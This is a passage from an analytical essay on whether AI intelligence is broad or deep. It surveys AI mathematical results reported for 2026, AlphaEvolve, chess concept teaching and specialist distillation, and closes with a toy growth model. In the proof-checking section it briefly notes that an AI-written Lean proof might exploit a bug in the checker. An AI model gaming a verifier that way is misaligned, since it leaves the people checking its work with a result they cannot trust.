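Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right that no single scale can fairly rank both people and machines, although one scale works better among current language models than their argument might lead us to expect. A single component accounts for 77% or 90% of the variation among language models, which makes their intelligence look close to linear. But these models have similar designs and were trained on much of the same text. A scale can rank similar models well and still fail for anything else, as happened when researchers added people to the Epoch index.

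### Deep or contingent?

Training a model on mathematics made it worse at coding, which rules out a purely deep world. Practice on algorithms doubled its algebra score, so the world is not purely contingent either. The experiments fit something in between. Mathematics, science and much of coding seem to share an ability, so progress in one helps the others. Instruction following, tool use, logic puzzles and table reading improve mainly when developers train for them.

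The evidence for this mixture is fairly good for models of up to 32 billion parameters, although it depends on Qwen models and does not clearly separate skill from format. For the leading models, the evidence weakly favours the contingent world. It consists mainly of the persistent difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's strengths and the practice of training separate specialists.

Transfer might also grow with scale, which would make the largest models more like the deep world. Wu and colleagues' generalist beat the mathematics specialist by less than one point at 4 billion parameters and by about seven at 8 billion. But their 4-billion-parameter model was a later release and started out much better at mathematics than the larger one, so the wider gap at 8 billion may only reflect that the larger model had more left to learn. A proper test would use several sizes of the same model with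 the same training.

If the leading models are closer to the contingent world, their breadth could still keep growing. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many skills developers can train into one model. But developers would have to pay for each improvement, and progress across many fields would depend on investment continuing to grow.

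## Did breadth or depth produce AI's mathematical results of 2026?

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. It was the first time an AI had independently solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. Six months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. We know much more about what the geometry result required than about the Riemann proof, because nine mathematicians analyzed the geometry proof and published their reactions.

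### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. On a grid of whole-number coordinates, a point has 12 neighbours at distance 5. Four lie along the axes, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns that distance into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. A point has 24 neighbours at distance √325, because 325 is 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15², so shrinking the grid by a factor of √325 gives about 12*n* pairs.

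Erdős picked distances whose squares are sums of two squares in as many ways as possible. His grids reach

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* grows too, very slowly, so the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that every other arrangement would have the same weakness. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was a constant times *n*^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

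The model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ above zero, and for infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. The improvement is small in one sense, because multiplying the number of points by 10^100 multiplies the guaranteed pairs per point by only about 25. But the exponent stays the same as *n* grows, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than any grid of the same size.

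### From the grid to number fields

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shortened version of the proof. It starts by treating each grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers Gaussian integers. Two points are a unit apart if the difference between their numbers has size 1, so the task is to find a set of numbers with many such differences.

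Prime numbers supply these unit steps. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has size 1 and corresponds to the 3-4-5 triangle again. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, split the same way, and each adds a choice of which factor to put on top, so the number of possible unit steps multiplies. But each prime also makes the denominator larger, which requires a finer grid with more points. In Erdős's grid, adding primes still produces a net gain, but the gain gets smaller each time.

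The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding the roots of some equation to the ordinary fractions. In larger fields, a single prime can split into many factors. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and moves through a sequence of larger and larger fields, instead of adding primes to one field. The shortened proof needs only one prime, and Alon and colleagues use 101 as an example.

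Suppose that a field contains *f* pairs of factors of 101. Each pair offers its own choice, so the number of unit steps per point grows roughly as *a*^*f*, for some number *a* above 1. The number of points also grows exponentially, as *b*^*f*. The total number of pairs is then about

*n*^(1 + log *a* / log *b*)

and *f* has dropped out. With the invented values *a* = 2 and *b* = 1,000,000, the exponent would be 1.05 for every field in the sequence, however large. The shortened proof's own exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is enough to refute Erdős.

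Larger fields could cancel the gain, because their whole numbers may be spread more thinly and may no longer factor uniquely into primes. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which both problems stay limited while 101 keeps splitting. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences in the 1960s, and number theorists knew the method well.

The numbers in these fields have *f* coordinates, so the last step turns them into points in a plane. The proof takes all the numbers inside a box and keeps one coordinate of each. In the fields it uses, a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. A unit step from any point in a slightly smaller box therefore lands inside the larger one, and few pairs are lost at the edges.

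### What the model had that people lacked

The model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search for proofs. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI gave it. The model produced the mathematical argument in one go, and people then used another OpenAI tool to improve the write-up.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the Erdős problems, thinks that people missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things:

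1. spend a lot of time on the problem;
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always believed it;
3. expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and spend a long time exploring them;
4. know enough about towers of number fields to see that existing theory could supply the right ones.

Only the fourth is about knowledge of a distant subject, and it supports the argument that a wide system can connect subjects that specialists keep apart. Several of the number theorists who found the proof easy to follow had barely heard of the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of them, believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked for a counterexample, they would have found one. Nobody had a reason to assemble them. The required knowledge was not very advanced, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, puts it at the level of a first- or second-semester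 graduate course.

But Jacob Tsimerman knew both halves of the answer and did not put them together. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited size. He thought of letting the fields grow but was put off because such constructions are hard to think through and often fail. Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because taking more and more points in any one field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a larger field would help.

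Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as a command of many techniques. Tsimerman suggests that AI can stay longer with a confusing construction without being overwhelmed. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that the model spent most of it looking for counterexamples. It quickly tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. Shankar concludes that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

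Patience is closest to Cotton-Barratt's fluid intelligence, the improvement a system gains by thinking for longer, and is neither breadth nor depth of knowledge. The unit distance result therefore seems to have needed broad knowledge of mathematics, graduate-level skill in the relevant parts, and a great deal of thought about an approach that experts expected to fail.

### How many hints would an expert need?

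Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, offers a way to say how hard such a proof is. Imagine the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no choices, an expert without them could try all 2^*k* combinations, so the difficulty is something like

2^*k* + *t*

where *t* is the time the expert needs once the hints are known. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction". Sawin suggested a further one, to use a sequence of growing fields while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short. He thinks that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, on the number of distinct distances, would have needed a much longer one because it used several surprising ideas.

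His formula also implies that persistence has limits. A system that tries a thousand times as many approaches as a person can cover only about ten more yes-or-no choices, since 2^10 is 1,024. A proof that needs 40 such choices has about a trillion combinations, so the system must have some sense of which are worth trying.

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because a counterexample can come from trying many things and getting lucky. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

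### Other Erdős problems

Many Erdős problems are much easier than this one. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and some of the solutions were already years old.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini model on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open and found answers to 13. Five of the answers, under 1% of the 700, seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Finding those eight was useful, but it took wide reading and no new mathematics. They suggest that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

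Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, is better evidence of independent thought. Experts had worked on it within a particular framing, and a model solved it without using that framing. Wide reading alone would, if anything, have pushed a model towards the published approach.

### From one problem to hundreds

Results came faster over the summer. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture both turned out to be false in late July. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at its usual prices. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question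 about the equations of fluid flow.

Then on 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 (about 9%) |
| Fully solved, as a share of the 372 | 63% |
| Special cases solved | 27% |
| Counterexamples | 78 (21%) |
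| Results with a complete proof in Lean, the proof checker | 42% |
| Papers withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Typical computing cost per result | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A wide system makes this kind of search possible because the same model can try thousands of problems across almost all of mathematics.

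Some of the results were also very deep. One concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge that narrows towards zero width. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

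Many of the problems were prominent. According to Leech and colleagues, the release appears to solve 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, and at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea, plausible in May, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

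### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and statements on which the theorems depend.

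*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two standard steps. The estimate shows that certain sums over the primes up to *x*, minus their expected value, stay below about *x*^(1/2) over long enough ranges of *x*. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the centre line would push the sums above that limit, so there are no zeros on that side. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

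The idea for the estimate comes from a simpler setting in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov had proved a version of the hypothesis there using multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. For example, *x*² vanishes twice at zero, because its derivative, 2*x*, is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes using theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates one degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested chaining about √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

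Alpöge says he found how to combine two ideas in a toy problem and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts. It also built on one of those results, a Stepanov-style argument published on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline runs from that date to 16 November. The proof is therefore better evidence of what Claude can do with a strong mathematician than of what it can do alone.

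Experts have been more confident that the proof is correct than about what is new in it. Torres reports that Terence Tao, after a first look, thought it drew on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other subjects. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for that part.

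The proof's length is a poor measure of its depth. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. By 25 November, Rubinstein was checking a shortened version.

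### Does AI only apply known techniques widely?

One explanation for these results is that AI models know every published technique and have time to try each one on every problem. The unit distance proof is the best evidence for this. Its main tools had been in the literature for decades, and Gowers thinks an expert would have needed few hints to find the proof. The October result on the zeta function also fits. Its paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

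The long list of successes can't settle the question, because a machine that tries thousands of problems will solve the ones that suit it. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observed in May that the best autonomous results had come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If one open problem in ten can be solved with a known technique that no one has tried on it, a machine with no original ideas could solve 400 out of 4,000. Litt says such problems might exist because the people working on them have settled on the wrong approach or the wrong belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field that few of them know.

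This objection applies much less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out long before AI could attempt it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says it was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign. Generations of number theorists had tried the known techniques on it. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas.

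The October solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions also departs from what specialists expected. The problem is whether a single algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof does not use such a formula. This result and the one on problem 1196 are strong evidence that AI does more than repeat the standard approach to each problem.

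One can still defend the weaker claim that AI has mostly recombined existing theory and created little of its own. The ingredients of the Riemann proof fit that description, although its chain of theta lifts may turn out to be a new method once people understand it. But much of the best human mathematics also recombines existing theory. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected existing theories, and few people would conclude from this that he lacked depth.

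Whether we call these models wide or tall depends on where we draw the boundaries between fields. A model that solves problems the best mathematicians could not is tall if mathematics is one field, but the unit distance result looks wide if we count algebraic number theory and discrete geometry as separate fields. The Riemann proof is harder to classify even within number theory, since few if any people have mastered most of the last 50 years' work on the subject. In that case, knowing more parts of the field seems to have made it possible to go further in it.

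### Solving problems and building theories

Gowers points out that mathematicians not only solve problems but also build theories, choose definitions and ask new questions. Litt thinks that well-known problems in his own field, algebraic geometry, usually need new theory and are seldom solved by a clever argument. In May he said that AI had so far had minimal impact there.

Bloom had a similar reservation about the unit distance result. He thinks it shows that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than anyone suspected. But a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample provides none. The Guth–Katz proof, by contrast, introduced tools that mathematicians later used to solve many other problems.

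Later results have begun to be useful in this way. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues link to a follow-up from outside the release. The result on Hilbert's tenth problem depended on two other new results from the same release. These are chains of theorems, but a theory also needs concepts that people or machines choose because they make a subject simpler. Gowers expects AI to be choosing such concepts at a high level soon.

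A proof checker can confirm a theorem in a day, but the value of a definition may take years to become clear. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for finding proofs and more for digesting them, until each result has, in the words McBurnett quotes, "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further, claiming that an argument isn't a proof unless it gives people understanding. That seems too strong, since the Lean code does establish that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume it. But they are right that most mathematicians wanted the explanation at least as much as the answer. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which professionals also had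 to study afterward.

### General models and specialised provers

Before 2025, the strongest mathematical AI was specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs. The Lean software checks each proof, much as the rules of Go determine who wins a game, so AlphaProof can practise on millions of problems without a human to mark its work. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, but some took up to three days.

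General language models overtook that score within a year. In an interview with Epoch AI before the unit distance result, Litt pointed out that basically every leading model had reached gold-medal standard at the latest Olympiad. General models then produced both the unit distance proof and the Riemann proof.

A prover that works only in Lean never accepts a false step, but someone has to translate each problem and its background theory into Lean first, and Mathlib covers only part of modern mathematics. A general model can also read the mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover. Wang thinks the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna about towers of number fields. A system trained only on Olympiad problems would not have seen those papers.

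The two approaches have since largely merged. General models now write Lean themselves, and Lean was all that Alpöge released. These models get their breadth from the text they are trained on, and they check their work with the verifier that specialist systems use.

This history favours general models, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The general models were newer and probably used far more computing power. We also don't know whether learning anything outside mathematics helped them. To find out, someone would have to train a model of the same size on mathematics alone and give it the same problems. The unit distance proof connects two parts of mathematics, so a tall system that had learned all of mathematics and nothing else might also have found it.

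### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematics suits both kinds of superintelligence. Nearly everything a mathematician needs to know is written down, unlike the laboratory know-how that Amodei described, so a model can learn it by reading. Testing an idea requires no patients, instruments or materials. Because the problems are precise and people or programs can check the proofs, developers can train a model on right and wrong answers. They can also discard its failed proofs when it attempts a new problem, so the model can be useful even if most of its attempts fail.

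Checking has its own difficulties. Before the Riemann proof appeared, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can do most of the checking, but someone has to read the formal statement. For the Riemann hypothesis that was easy, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is sound. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Wood warns that without a formal proof, it may be easier for a model to produce a convincing argument than a correct one.

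Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. Patel's forecast for AI research also starts from the results in mathematics. Williams says such skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be definitively tested the way a proof can, and much of what a planner needs to know about the couple and their families has never been written down.

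## Would breadth and depth strengthen each other in a combined system?

A system with both width and height might achieve more than a wide system and a tall one working separately. Its broad knowledge could suggest ideas for a deep search in one field, and the results could be useful in other fields. If each ability made the other grow faster, progress could accelerate.

### Two feedback loops

Cotton-Barratt's *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* describes two such loops. In the knowledge production loop, a system produces new knowledge by thinking or acting with what it already knows. The new knowledge improves its quick answers, and perhaps its reasoning, so it starts the next round more capable. With enough computing power, the loop may improve performance a great deal. AlphaZero's self-play is an example.

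Language models in early 2025 only partly completed the loop. Developers could train a model on the best reasoning of an earlier one, but the models produced little that was new to civilisation. This has changed in mathematics. The Riemann proof built on a result from OpenAI's October release, so one company's model used knowledge that another company's model had produced, although it did so through a published paper and a human expert.

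The second loop improves the system's thinking algorithms. A system might use its knowledge to design a better search procedure, and then think better in every later round. Cotton-Barratt calls this the fluid intelligence enhancement loop and considers it closer to what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. But the system might need many rounds of building on its own new knowledge before it found a fundamental improvement to its algorithms. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that knowledge production alone could make AI transformative, without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence.

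In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's essay, Oliver Sourbut argued that well-chosen experiments drive the production of knowledge. A system that acts without seeking information will observe something new now and then, but it will learn far more from the same time and materials if it looks for informative situations at the edge of what it knows. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams. Testing the doses in order could take 1,000 experiments, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes about ten. Sourbut describes a cycle in which good taste in experiments leads to better experiments, whose results improve that taste.

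### How the loops relate to wide and tall

In the simplest account of these loops, width is the stock of knowledge and height is the ability to think beyond it. A wide model supplies facts and methods, long reasoning or a search uses them to produce something new in one field, and the result is added to the stock. This describes a language model connected to a search program fairly well.

It describes other systems badly. AlphaZero completes the knowledge production loop within one game, so the loop can make a system taller without making it wider. A machine that ran Swanson's method continuously could keep getting wider, because each link it found between two literatures would add to its knowledge and suggest further links, but it might never surpass a specialist at anything. A system can also be tall from stored knowledge alone, like Cotton-Barratt's imaginary model trained on future science.

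The enhancement loop is hard to classify as either wide or tall. New knowledge in one field raises a system's score in that field and in any others where it applies, whereas a better way of thinking could raise its score wherever thinking helps, increasing both breadth and depth. But if the improved algorithm needed a verifier, as AlphaZero's training does, it would help only in fields that have one.

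So a system can run either loop without its breadth and depth helping each other. They help each other only if knowledge of other fields helps the system go deeper in one, and deep results in one field help it in others.

### From breadth to depth: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, connects a language model's general knowledge to an automatic evaluator. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle:

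1. A person provides a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluation function scores the changed program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
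5. The result goes into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, and the cycle repeats.

This is a form of evolution in which the language model supplies the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model draws on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the user, rather than changing characters at random. The method can work even if most suggestions are bad, because the evaluator filters those out. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes the faster one as maximising the breadth of ideas and the stronger one as providing depth. Breadth here means the number of ideas, not the number of fields they come from.

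The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers by the school method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because each can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided again. Two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices have six levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls to (48/49)^6 of what it was, a saving of about 12%.

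AlphaEvolve found this procedure indirectly, by improving a standard program that searches for such procedures through gradual numerical adjustment. In the example Novikov and colleagues show, this took 15 mutations, which added random noise, a penalty on large values and other techniques familiar from training neural networks. Knowledge of machine learning thus helped solve a problem in algebra, though the two subjects were already close because the starting program used a method from machine learning.

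| Task | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | New records for 14 combinations of matrix sizes |
| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | Matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20% |
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average |
| A key routine in Gemini | Made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |

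The last two figures come from Google Cloud, which sells access to the system.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaEvolve's general knowledge mattered. DeepMind had already built AlphaTensor, a reinforcement learning system only for this kind of matrix problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaTensor the specialist and AlphaEvolve the generalist. AlphaEvolve got further, but it was also newer, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model, whereas its predecessor FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. But a stronger model writes better code as well as having broader knowledge, and the better code could explain the gain.

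*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of breadth. It describes DeepEvolve, which searches the scientific literature for ideas before changing the code. DeepEvolve clearly outperformed evolution without the literature search, and in broader scientific fields a lack of good ideas seemed to be the bottleneck. However, DeepEvolve also had a debugging agent and could edit several files at once, so the literature search may account for only part of the improvement.

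The evaluator limits where this can work. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, which rules out most of medicine. AlphaEvolve also completes the knowledge production loop only within each problem. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, the search happens while the language model is in use and does not train it on the problem. The database stores what worked, but the model's weights do not change. Its discoveries help with other problems only if somebody puts them into a prompt or later training data.

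The faster Gemini training is a small step towards the enhancement loop, since AlphaEvolve helped to train the kind of model it runs on. But if every generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

### From depth to breadth: teaching AlphaZero's chess

A tall system's knowledge may be hard for others to use. AlphaZero's concepts exist only in its network's weights, so somebody has to extract them before a person or another machine can learn them.

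Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to do this for chess. They looked for concepts associated with AlphaZero's plans, representing each one as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers it computes while evaluating a position. They kept the concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another program could learn from examples. Then they made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept.

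Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, each studied three or four concepts. They first tried a set of puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
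| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move left a weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all of the first four puzzles on this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

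The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that total correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. There was no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One player found the right move for a concept at first but missed it in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to principles such as getting the king to safety, and that some concepts may need more examples.

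The study is decent evidence that others can learn from a tall system. It is weaker evidence that depth produces breadth, because the grandmasters learned only about chess. A language model could learn chess concepts in a similar way, but only the ones that apply outside chess would help it with other subjects.

### Specialists that teach a generalist

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek combined the skills of specialist models in six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each specialist from the same pretrained model, using a great deal of reinforcement learning in a single field. The specialists then generated training data for one general model. Models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively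 closed the gap. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3.5-Omni used a similar process.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) changes the last stage to on-policy distillation. The general model, called the student, writes its own answer to a problem. At each token, a specialist teacher calculates how probable it considers every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The measure of disagreement is

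*D* = Σ *p*(student) × log[*p*(student) / *p*(teacher)]

summed over the possible tokens. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, *D* is about 0.51. It falls to zero when they agree. The student learns from its own attempts, so it gets guidance in the situations that it actually reaches.

DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as the largest model in the transfer experiments described earlier. This shows that developers can combine specialists at that scale, but DeepSeek was building a product and did not run a controlled test of whether the fields helped one another.

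The student may also lose some skills. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared four ways to teach a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When the teachers were the same size, the student recovered about 95% to 98% of their performance. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, there was a tradeoff between matching the teachers and keeping other skills. On one set of agent tasks, ordinary training on example answers recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance but lowered the student's scores outside the fields it was learning by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation lowered those scores by only 3.3 points but recovered just 73.3% of the teachers' performance.

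Recovering each skill separately is also easier than combining them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model pairs of skills and then gave it tasks that needed both:

| Skills taught | Task that needs both | Before | After | Shortfall from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
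| Coding and tool use | Fixing faults in real software | 6.6 | 8.1 | 18% |
| Mathematics and long documents | Mathematics in long documents (average of two tests) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 24% |
| Coding and long documents | Questions about large bodies of code | 44.0 | 44.0 | 24% |

The students reached about 96% of their teachers' scores on tests of the separate skills, so weaker students can't fully explain the larger shortfall on combined tasks. In the last row, students that learned only coding scored 42 and those that learned only long documents scored 40, both below the original model's 44. Learning both brought the score back to 44.

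A student model may not gain all of its teacher's depth either. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, then made a teacher by training it further on problems with 11 to 14. A student learning from this teacher gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 steps, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither the teacher nor the student had practised.

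Two other results suggest that better training could reduce these gaps. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of a student model's school mathematics problems with a broader set, the student stopped losing ability on harder competitions and beat its much larger teacher on one of them. In a toy arithmetic task, a tiny network that practised two operations with a verifier eventually became better at combining them than networks that only imitated teachers. Unlike imitation, training with a verifier can reward an approach that no teacher uses. But the main experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and a preliminary test at 235 billion parameters gave no sign that the problem goes away with size.

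### An illustrative growth model

A toy model shows how much could depend on the strength of these effects. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *W* be a system's width and *T* its height, and suppose that each grows at a rate set by the other:

d*W*/d*t* = *a* · *T*^α

d*T*/d*t* = *b* · *W*^β

The constants *a* and *b* set the overall speed. The exponent α measures how strongly height speeds up the growth of width, and β measures how strongly width speeds up the growth of height. If α is 0.5, quadrupling a system's height doubles the rate at which it gains width.

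To find the long-run growth, suppose that *W* grows as *t*^*p* and *T* as *t*^*q*. The rate of growth of *W* is then proportional to *t*^(*p* − 1), so the first equation requires *p* − 1 = α*q*. The second requires *q* − 1 = β*p*. Solving the two together gives

*p* = (1 + α) / (1 − αβ)

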